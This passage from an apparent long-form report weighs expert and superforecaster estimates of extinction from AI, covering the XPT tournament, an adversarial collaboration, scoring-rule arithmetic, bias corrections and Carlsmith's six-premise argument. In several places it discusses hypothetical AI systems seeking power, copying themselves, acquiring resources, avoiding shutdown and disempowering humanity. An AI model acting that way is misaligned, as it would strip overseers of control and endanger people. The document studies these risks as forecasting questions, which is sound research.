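The medians hide disagreement within both groups. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. Among the superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1% and the lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the graph that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduce.

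The medians for superforecasters and AI experts differ by a factor of eight, but estimates within each group vary far more. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and among the others, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, with two far below that, but their estimates for extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is the median of widely differing estimates, so knowing that somebody is a superforecaster tells you little about what they will say.

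The experts were also a mixed group. One participating superforecaster, who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody on the expert side with substantial knowledge of machine learning. Readers pointed out in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. The tournament therefore had selection effects, as other surveys do. ESPAI, with its thousands of respondents, is better evidence of what machine-learning researchers think than the 29 people who stayed to the end of a four-month tournament.

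Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates than their colleagues, which seems to favour the low estimates. The top fifth of the superforecasters, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of the experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, a twelfth of the figure for all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting events, these participants' estimates deserve more trust.

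There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also forecast more accurately on short-run questions. Nobody knows whether this holds for questions about the end of the century. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed many forecasts together, so they may just know each other well. People also commonly assume that others think roughly as they do. Most participants in the tournament gave low answers, so anyone who made that assumption would score well if their own answer was low and badly if it was high, regardless of which was nearer the truth.

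*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports a pattern that fits this. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, and their own forecasts were extreme only at long range. The paper suggests that people on both sides looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were in less danger of being embarrassed by the result. That would explain why four months of argument hardly changed anyone's views. It would also apply to the sceptics, who faced no more risk than the worried participants of being proved wrong about 2100.

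### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. Participants had to cover dozens of questions, mostly in comment threads with strangers under anonymous usernames, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not seen the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other subjects.

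The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a 22-person adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the recruitment of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. This time everyone worked only on AI, for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued in writing and on video calls, and by the end could summarise the other side's arguments well.

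They still hardly moved. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even that fall owed little to the sceptics. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. (The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the distance between 0.12% and 20% does not measure how far apart superforecasters and experts are in general.)

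One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued, as many critics would, that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument fails to bring a group of smart people with good forecasting records close to your view, the reader said, that is a very strong sign that it is not good enough to overcome this presumption. The reader would have felt differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to even 1 or 2%.

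After 80 hours, it is hard to say that the sceptics hadn't heard the case. But their failure to change their minds is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in adversarial collaborations often don't. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The concerned group also spent weeks listening to people with excellent records and mostly kept its views, so an observer can't judge which side is right from the fact that neither moved much.

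The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their estimates for 2100. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment research, such as whether people find ways to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given. Another was whether major powers fight a war lasting at least a year, possibly because that would set off a race to build more powerful systems. The sceptics' cruxes were about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Economic growth and progress in many ordinary AI capabilities mattered less to both sides than one might expect from public debate.

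The crux that stood out for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Karger explains in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that, if it happened, they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. If it did not happen by 2030, the concerned group would become less worried, because years of progress would have passed without this danger appearing.

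Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between the median pair, one person from each side, only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The expected change is small partly because a sceptic who gives an event a 1% chance expects, 99 times out of 100, to learn nothing from it. If a demonstration of this kind did happen, the sceptics say it would multiply their estimate by ten.

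The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% probability to a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed on how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

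Rodriguez took this to mean that even the sceptics are not confident things will go well and just think it will take longer for them to go badly. That is partly right, but the question about the next thousand years also covered more outcomes. Besides extinction, it counted AI halving the human population or causing average well-being to fall below four out of ten. Somebody could give 30% to that list and still think extinction very unlikely in any century. We can't tell from the two totals how much of the agreement comes from the longer period and how much from the wider set of outcomes.

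The remaining disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Many of them still found their own estimates alarming. One said that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

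### What the first resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, on topics covering AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute compared the forecasts with these answers. It summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* This was the first test of the argument from track records on the forecasters who had given the famous estimates.

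Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
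| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The four results are not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind most of them, and someone who missed that improvement would have missed all four. It is therefore safer to treat them as closer to one big surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps three to one. If the results were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

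The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Their better results on AI were therefore not simply due to being better informed. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

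Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

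The institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not occur, and partly to quantities that usually change slowly and continued to do so. Critics of high estimates can argue that if intelligent people who think hard about unusual events forecast less accurately than a rule that always predicts "nothing will happen", they may be giving such events too much probability. But forecasters in the same tournament gave too little probability to fast progress in AI, where "nothing will change" would have been a terrible forecast. How the lesson applies to extinction depends on whether extinction is more like the unlikely events that did not occur or the AI progress that surprised the forecasters.

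Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no relationship with their views about long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Among the members of the public whom the institute also tested, the more accurate ones did tend to give lower estimates of risk. The study could have missed a weak relationship, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly, and a rough measure makes any correlation look smaller than it is. Even so, the critics' argument depends on more accurate forecasters being less worried, and the data collected to test this did not show that pattern among the participants.

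This leaves little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% on the basis of track records. The experts haven't earned deference either, since forecasting AI benchmarks more accurately is little evidence that they can predict whether capable AI would kill anybody. The superforecasters' low estimate still deserves some weight as the considered opinion of careful people from outside the field, but it needs as much supporting argument as anyone else's.

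### Accurate forecasters who are worried

Some people with outstanding records give much higher estimates. Misha Yagudin, Eli Lifland and Nuño Sempere founded Samotsvety, a small forecasting team that recruits mainly for accuracy on public forecasting sites. According to Lifland, the three founders took three of the top four places on one such site, ahead of every superforecaster who competed there. In 2022, 11 members of the team estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes before sufficiently advanced AI. Their combined estimate was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

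Most of them had at least read Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI, and the team had discussed it section by section over several weeks. They knew the arguments, and they must have understood forecasting practice too. A reader commenting on the tournament's announcement noted that Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus for strong performance in his yearly prediction contests, and that both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and the comparison could easily be confounded.

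The warning is fair, because the team is also an example of the selection effect. Some members joined through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism. When he combined only the answers of the five members who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining, the result was 14%, compared with 25% for the whole team. On a second question, about the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, the figures were 23% for the five and 38% for everyone. Both comparisons suggest that the social circle influenced the estimates, but five people are too few to measure how much, and several of them had become more involved in the movement since joining.

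The outcomes differ too, since a takeover that left humanity alive would count for Samotsvety and not for the XPT, but it would be hard to explain the whole gap between 25% and 0.38% that way. Metaculus, which is open to anyone and relies less on recruitment by friends, had 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100 in the figures Hadshar collected. That is five times the superforecasters' median and not far below the XPT experts'. The claim that good forecasters give low estimates is true of one well-known group in 2022, but it is not a general rule.

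### Would a record reveal someone who exaggerates rare risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a deeper objection to arguments from track records. They claim that a forecaster could overestimate rare dangers by a factor of thousands and still get an excellent score, because the exaggeration affects few forecasts and lowers the score only slightly on each.

Their argument uses two scoring rules. Under the *Brier score*, a forecaster loses the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.01², or 0.0001. Under the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster gets the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A 1% forecast scores ln 0.99, about −0.01, if the event doesn't happen and ln 0.01, about −4.6, if it does.

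Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster habitually overestimates tiny probabilities. They compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, but G never goes below 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G must answer about a hundred million questions before there is a 95% chance that F has the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

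The size of these numbers depends on an assumption they state but do not dwell on, that F and G forecast *different* events. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, since one forecaster may have had easier questions or more lucky outcomes, and F's tiny advantage is hard to detect amid that noise. If both answer the same questions, the luck cancels out, because F and G give identical forecasts and get identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%.

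The following calculation for shared questions is original to this report. Here *p* is the true probability and *e* is G's floor of 0.01. The two scores differ only when *p* is below *e*.

- If the event happens, G does better, by ln(*e*/*p*).
- If it does not happen, F does better, by about *e* − *p*.
- Averaged over values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to *e*, F's expected lead is *e*/4 per question, and the average squared difference between the scores is also about *e*/4.
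- When questions of every probability are included, only a share *e* of them are this rare, so both averages shrink to *e*²/4, or 0.000025.

For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected total lead has to be 1.645 times its standard deviation. With *N* questions, that requires

N ≈ 1.645² × (average squared difference) ÷ (expected lead)²

which is 2.71 × 4/*e*², or about 108,000. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, it is 2.71 × 4/*e*, or about 1,080. The same steps for the Brier score give 2.71 × 3/*e*² and 2.71 × 3/*e*.

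| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Shared, all probabilities | About 108,000 | About 81,000 |
| Shared, all below 1% | About 1,080 | About 810 |

These figures are approximate. Only five or six of 1,080 rare events would be expected to happen, and with so few the formula is slightly too optimistic. But the drop from a hundred million to about a thousand makes the test feasible, though still a large research project. With a list of a thousand unlikely events that will be settled within a year, an institute could find out which forecasters never give low enough probabilities.

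Crude exaggeration would show up even sooner. G puts the one-in-a-million danger at 1%. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events of that kind expects about three to happen. If they are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred questions are enough to raise serious doubt about 1%, without a rival forecaster. Lower probabilities need more events to raise the same doubt, nearly 800 for 0.38% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

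So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that the habit is undetectable in principle, but right that existing records cannot reveal it. Questions on forecasting sites are mostly about events that could easily go either way, and users choose which ones to answer. The XPT has 38 resolved questions across all subjects. Karger says in the interview that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. Even a perfect score on a thousand rare events would not answer the other part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, that AI extinction may be too unlike those events for the skill to carry over.

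### Does the logarithmic score reward high answers?

They also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to give higher estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. The penalty for an overestimate is very small. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure where in a wide range the truth lies should report a number near the top.

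The point about zero is correct, but the rest doesn't follow. If the true probability is a small number *p* and a forecaster reports *f* times as much, the expected loss compared with an honest answer is roughly *p* × (*f* − 1 − ln *f*), which is again an original calculation. If *p* is 0.1%, the loss averages 0.0067 for saying 1% and 0.0014 for saying 0.01%. Overstating a small risk tenfold therefore loses nearly five times as much as understating it tenfold, because the small losses from overstating occur on almost every question and add up to more than the rare, large losses from understating. A forecaster who dreads a single humiliating miss might still shade the number upwards, but doing so would worsen their expected score.

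Narayanan and Kapoor put the argument more carefully in a footnote. They write that a forecaster with a range of possible values in mind does best by reporting the mean of that range, while the median might be closer to what we intuitively call the person's true belief. For example, someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be one in a million, one in ten thousand or one in a hundred has a median of 0.01% and a mean of about 0.34%.

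But the mean is the right answer to the forecaster's question. If one ball in a million is black in one urn, one in ten thousand in a second and one in a hundred in a third, a ball drawn from an urn picked at random will be black about 0.34% of the time. Anyone who bets as if the chance were 0.01% will lose money, so reporting 0.34% does not exaggerate the risk. The estimate does come almost entirely from the most pessimistic of the three possibilities, and a critic who could show that this possibility deserves a weight of less than a third would have a good reason to lower the estimate.

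The logarithmic score cannot have inflated the XPT's estimates of extinction by 2100, because the institute used reciprocal scoring for those, which rewarded participants for guessing what the others would say.

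## Do motives and group pressure raise the estimates?

Critics suspect that the influence of forecasters' friends, employers and donors pushes estimates of AI risk upward. Three different claims are often treated as one. The first is that members of the AI safety community give high numbers to show loyalty. The second is that the community has worked much harder on arguments for doom than on arguments against it, so even an honest reader gets a one-sided picture. The third is that companies and campaigners profit from alarm.

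### High numbers as a sign of loyalty

Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that claiming a high P(doom) "seems to have become a way to signal one's identity and commitment". They call the AI safety community a bit insular and its echo chamber deafening. These are impressions, since they cite no measurements.

An experiment could test whether loyalty inflates the estimates. Researchers would randomly split a group in two, then tell one half that colleagues will see their estimates and the other half that theirs will be anonymous. If loyalty has this effect, the first half should give higher estimates. None of the surveys described so far made this comparison.

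The evidence of group pressure is mostly anecdotal. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a Twitter joke, recalled from memory because the writer could not find it again, that anyone whose P(doom) is too low can now be refused entry to the "EA cuddle pile". An automatically generated summary under the post describes the term P(doom) as a polarising ingroup signal. The joke suggests that some people have noticed pressure to give higher estimates, but it doesn't show how many percentage points that pressure adds.

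The survey results are consistent with group pressure raising the estimates, but they don't prove it. Nobody at the February 2026 summit gave less than 5%, while a quarter of the XPT's AI experts, who mostly argued under anonymous usernames, gave 0.25% or less. Social pressure against low estimates would produce that pattern, but so would inviting people who were already worried. Group loyalty also can't explain why machine-learning researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, since they had no such group to impress.

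The AI safety field leaves some room for dissent. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but he met more opposition to standard views than he had expected. All of them were at least somewhat persuaded of the risk, so the interviews show that members of the field can disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, but not what happens to members who stop believing in the risk.

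In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share both values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities hold it together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university club, reads its books and forums, takes a job building language models because of them, and only later notices how far one community has shaped these decisions.

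Such a student could easily pick up a P(doom) along with everything else. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community maintains itself, not whether its estimates are too high. They also chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study can't show whether AI safety researchers conform more than, say, the AI ethicists who criticise them. The notes to a podcast episode with Ahmed, Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, go further and describe a community sustained by urgency that it keeps reproducing. According to the notes, much of that urgency comes from American fear that China will build AGI first. That fear seems more likely to make people build faster than to raise their P(doom).

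Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the study. They conclude from it that nobody should reject a view just because its holders rely on forecasting where other scientists rely on peer review, but that nobody has to defer to the community on its own subject either. That seems right, and it makes the summit's 25% somewhat less authoritative, though it doesn't supply a lower number.

### Searching harder on one side

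In a 2023 essay, Nuño Sempere argued that people have put far more effort into finding arguments for doom than into finding arguments against it. The available arguments are therefore lopsided, so even a newcomer who reads all of them and weighs them fairly will come away too worried. His argument doesn't depend on anyone showing off or conforming.

A hypothetical example shows how much uneven search effort could matter. Suppose there are ten equally good arguments on each side, and anyone who searches for a year has a 10% chance of finding any given one. Twenty people looking for arguments for doom will together find about nine of the ten, because 1 − 0.9²⁰ is 88%. Two people looking for arguments against it will find about two, because 1 − 0.9² is 19%. If each argument for doom multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each argument against divides them by 1.5, someone who reads all eleven will multiply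 the odds by 1.5⁷, or about 17, even though reading all twenty would leave the odds unchanged.

The distortion shrinks as the search for arguments goes on. After ten years, the two sceptics will have found about nine of their arguments and the other side will have found all ten, so the reader's odds will be only about 1.5 times too high. According to the Los Angeles Times, the debate about superhuman AI goes back to online forums in the 1990s. Sceptics have therefore had plenty of time to search, but this reduces the distortion only if enough of them did.

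To show that the actual stock of arguments is lopsided, Sempere would need to count the people and money on each side, then show that a serious new search for counter-arguments finds good ones. There is decent evidence of unequal effort. Ahmed and colleagues describe the large sums that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed to the community's causes in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research and media projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but they found that the community was still strong. Universities are at least supposed to promote people for refuting their colleagues' theories. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

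However, unequal effort doesn't prove that good counter-arguments are missing. Nobody funds an institute to argue that asteroids are harmless, and this hasn't made the literature on asteroids worse. AI companies could also outspend any safety charity if they wanted to fund counter-arguments, and they would have strong reasons to publish good ones.

The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts is the closest thing to the search for objections that Sempere would need. It reversed the usual imbalance, since the sceptics put in far more hours than the concerned participants, but their arguments hardly changed the concerned participants' views. If a decisive objection to AI risk had been missed only because nobody had looked for it, we might expect the sceptics to have found it, but eleven people working for eight weeks is little compared with two decades of work on the other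 side.

### Who gains from alarm?

The Los Angeles Times reports that some cynics think the biggest AI companies stress the danger in order to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. It doesn't name them or give any evidence. Internal messages showing plans for such a campaign would be good evidence. It would also be good evidence if a company repeatedly supported costly rules for everyone else but stopped talking about dangers that would bring rules against itself.

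Campaigners and research organisations have a financial interest in high estimates too, because a donor will presumably pay more to prevent a 10% chance of extinction than a 0.01% chance. The Future Fund's grants show that concern about AI could attract funding, but not that the money raised anyone's estimate. One test would be whether estimates fell among the fund's grantees after it collapsed, but the evidence so far includes no such comparison.

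The theory also has trouble with what some of the most alarmed people want. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Yudkowsky wants a hard stop to the training of superhuman systems. A dominant company might welcome an expensive licensing scheme, but it would hardly welcome a ban on its next product. (Yudkowsky's own institute could still gain donations and readers from the campaign, so this objection only answers the claim about companies.)

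The same people also have strong motives to play the danger down. Companies want customers and investors, their staff own shares, and few people like to think that their job might kill their children. Some industry leaders who are less worried oppose new guardrails, arguing that the United States must control the most powerful models, so they have a clear interest in a low estimate.

Alarm about AI may already have cost OpenAI a great deal. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), a report in an Israeli business daily, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. Estimates suggested the listing would value the company at more than $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. Globes acknowledges that Altman may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic continued to prepare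 its own listing while its chief executive was calling for slower development, so a cynic could still question the company's motives.

A motive doesn't refute an argument. If somebody claims that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, the claim's truth doesn't depend on who pays their salary, and readers can check the reasoning. Motives matter more when a person offers only a number and asks others to trust it. Most published values of P(doom) are closer to that, so it is fair to ask about the motives behind high estimates, provided one also asks about those behind low ones.

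### A resignation two months too early

Jacob Coxon's resignation is hard to explain if the warnings are marketing. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added that this was no marketing stunt. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios that he gave up his equity by leaving. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before their stock vests.

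Coxon's denial that he was marketing is weak evidence, since someone who was marketing would deny it too. The shares he lost are better evidence. He said he had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's value, and if he had only wanted attention, he could have waited two months and kept the money. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasts him with people who left earlier, most of whom stayed for years and cashed out first.

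He did keep his OpenAI stock, NDTV also reports. He still stands to gain if talk of doom makes AI companies look powerful and raises their value. If it frightens investors, he has damaged his own savings twice over. He also gained an audience, with more than 125 million views of his post by Mint's count. On balance he very probably means what he says, which answers the charge of lying in his case. But sincere people can be mistaken, and they can absorb a belief from colleagues.

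Coxon also wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. But this is one former employee's account of private conversations, and it concerns executives, who have shareholders to reassure. It is quite possible that people exaggerate their fears on a forum full of worried friends and understate them to a journalist.

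His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that at Anthropic "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times. This could be because senior employees know more or because they probably own more shares, and the remark gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

Anyone who uses insiders' behavior as evidence about AI risk has to let it raise their estimate as well as lower it. A critic who takes insiders' silence as a sign that AI is safe but dismisses their warnings as advertising can only lower the estimate, whatever the insiders know.

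### How much to take off for bias

Suspected bias is easiest to account for using odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. New evidence multiplies the odds by what is often called a Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone, and then a group of experts warns that it will. If they would give this warning 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, hearing it multiplies your odds by 4 and raises your estimate to 3.9%. Now suppose loyalty or money would lead them to give the warning 60% of the time when it is false. Hearing it then multiplies your odds by only 1.33 and raises your estimate to 1.3%. If they would give the warning whatever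 the facts were, your estimate stays at 1%.

If you put the probability of extinction from AI at 1% before hearing the experts' warnings, learning that the experts are biased gives you no reason to go below 1%. Bias can make their warnings worthless as evidence, but that isn't evidence of safety. A critic who says the experts "would say that anyway" has given a reason to ignore them, but still needs a separate argument for the estimate you started with.

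Someone whose own estimate comes from inside the community needs a different correction, because they have no estimate free of the community's influence to return to. They have to guess the factor by which their odds are inflated and divide by it.

### From 37.5% to 3.38%, then up to 17.42%

In 2025, Liam Robins, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated probabilities for a list of claims about AI and combined them into a P(doom) of 37.5%, which he thought was far too high. He then adjusted it for biases and for considerations his model had left out, and arrived at 3.38%. The adjustments divided his odds by about 17, from 0.6 to 0.035. The forum version of the post, Robins (2025), *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, has lower figures, 30.63% and 2.76%, but makes the same adjustments.

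He used three factors: 0.75 for the record of failed predictions of doom, 0.2 for the superforecasters' low estimates, and 0.6 for AI developers and senior officials carrying on as if there were little danger. Their product is 0.09.

Robins called these Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds. Applying them correctly divides the odds by 11 and gives 5.1%. The error matters more for higher starting estimates. An estimate of 99% would fall to 8.9% by his method but only to about 90% by the correct one. A reader of the post noticed that with these factors the answer could never exceed 9%, regardless of the rest of the analysis.

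Even dividing by 11 needs more support than he gave. Multiplying the three factors together requires them to be independent, but superforecasters already know that past predictions of doom were wrong and that AI companies are still building AI. Their low estimates probably reflect both facts, so using all three factors counts some of the same evidence twice. The superforecasters' factor alone would have given him an estimate of 10.7%.

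A record of similar forecasts would best justify dividing by 17. If people had often used this sort of reasoning to reach probabilities near 37.5%, and the events had happened only about one time in thirty, the discount would be right. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, and the figures from earlier sections allow only rough comparisons.

| Basis for the discount | Odds divided by | 37.5% becomes |
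|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety's five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, compared with the whole team | 2 | 23% |
| ESPAI's median of 5%, compared with the summit's 25% | 6 | 9% |
| Robins's three factors, applied correctly | 11 | 5.1% |
| Robins's actual result | 17 | 3.4% |

The Samotsvety comparison is small, but it comes closest to isolating the effect of a social circle, and the factor is about 2 on both of the team's questions. The second row mixes any effect of group pressure with the effects of who was invited, the different questions and any real knowledge the attendees had. A factor of 17 from bias is possible, as the invented example of lopsided effort showed, but it is larger than either of these rough comparisons suggests.

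A year later Robins raised his estimate to 17.42%. His unadjusted figure had risen only slightly, to 42.22%, which the old adjustment factors would have reduced to 3.8%. Almost all of the increase came from changing the adjustment, as he said.

He dropped the factor for failed prophecies because he now thought most of them came from cranks with little connection to the science, which made them a poor comparison. He also dropped the factor for developers and officials. In 2025 he had granted that companies gain by playing risks down, but argued that their leaders would stop if they truly expected AI to kill their own families. One reader, a government official, had told him that he greatly overestimated what senior officials know. He later called his earlier view politically naive, because developers might think the risk worth taking, or might want to stop but be unable to do so alone while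 rivals continued. By then, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories, including company co-founders, had also signed a July 2026 open letter calling for a coordinated slowdown.

If insiders' silence had been evidence of safety, their speaking up should have counted as evidence of danger, unless Robins thought they had some other reason for it. But he only removed the discount he had applied for their silence. This was cautious, and it makes sense if insiders' motives are so mixed that neither their silence nor their warnings provide much evidence about the risk.

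He still used the superforecasters' forecasts, but he replaced the factor with a weighted average that gave 60% of the weight to their latest median and 40% to his own figure. Their median for a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 was 0.88% and his figure was 42.22%, so the result was 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22%, or 17.42%. His own figure contributes 16.9 percentage points of that total.

Robins acknowledged that the 60% was largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives 4.9%. With the same opinion of AI and the same trust in the superforecasters, this method would have raised his P(doom) by about 1.5 percentage points in a year instead of 14.

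## Does a long chain of uncertain premises make extinction unlikely?

Robins reached his P(doom) by giving probabilities to a list of claims about AI and combining them. Many people build their estimates this way, and critics object to the lists. A conclusion that needs every claim on a list to be true can't be more likely than the least likely claim, and it is usually much less likely. Six claims with a 60% chance each give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so someone could find every step more plausible than not and still be almost sure that the conclusion is false. This arithmetic supports the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps.

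But six claims at 90% each give 53%. The number of steps settles little until someone has argued about how strong each step is.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain of premises is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected superforecasters' probabilities for the same premises.

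| Premise, supposing that those above it are true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
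| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate they stated | About 5% | 1% |

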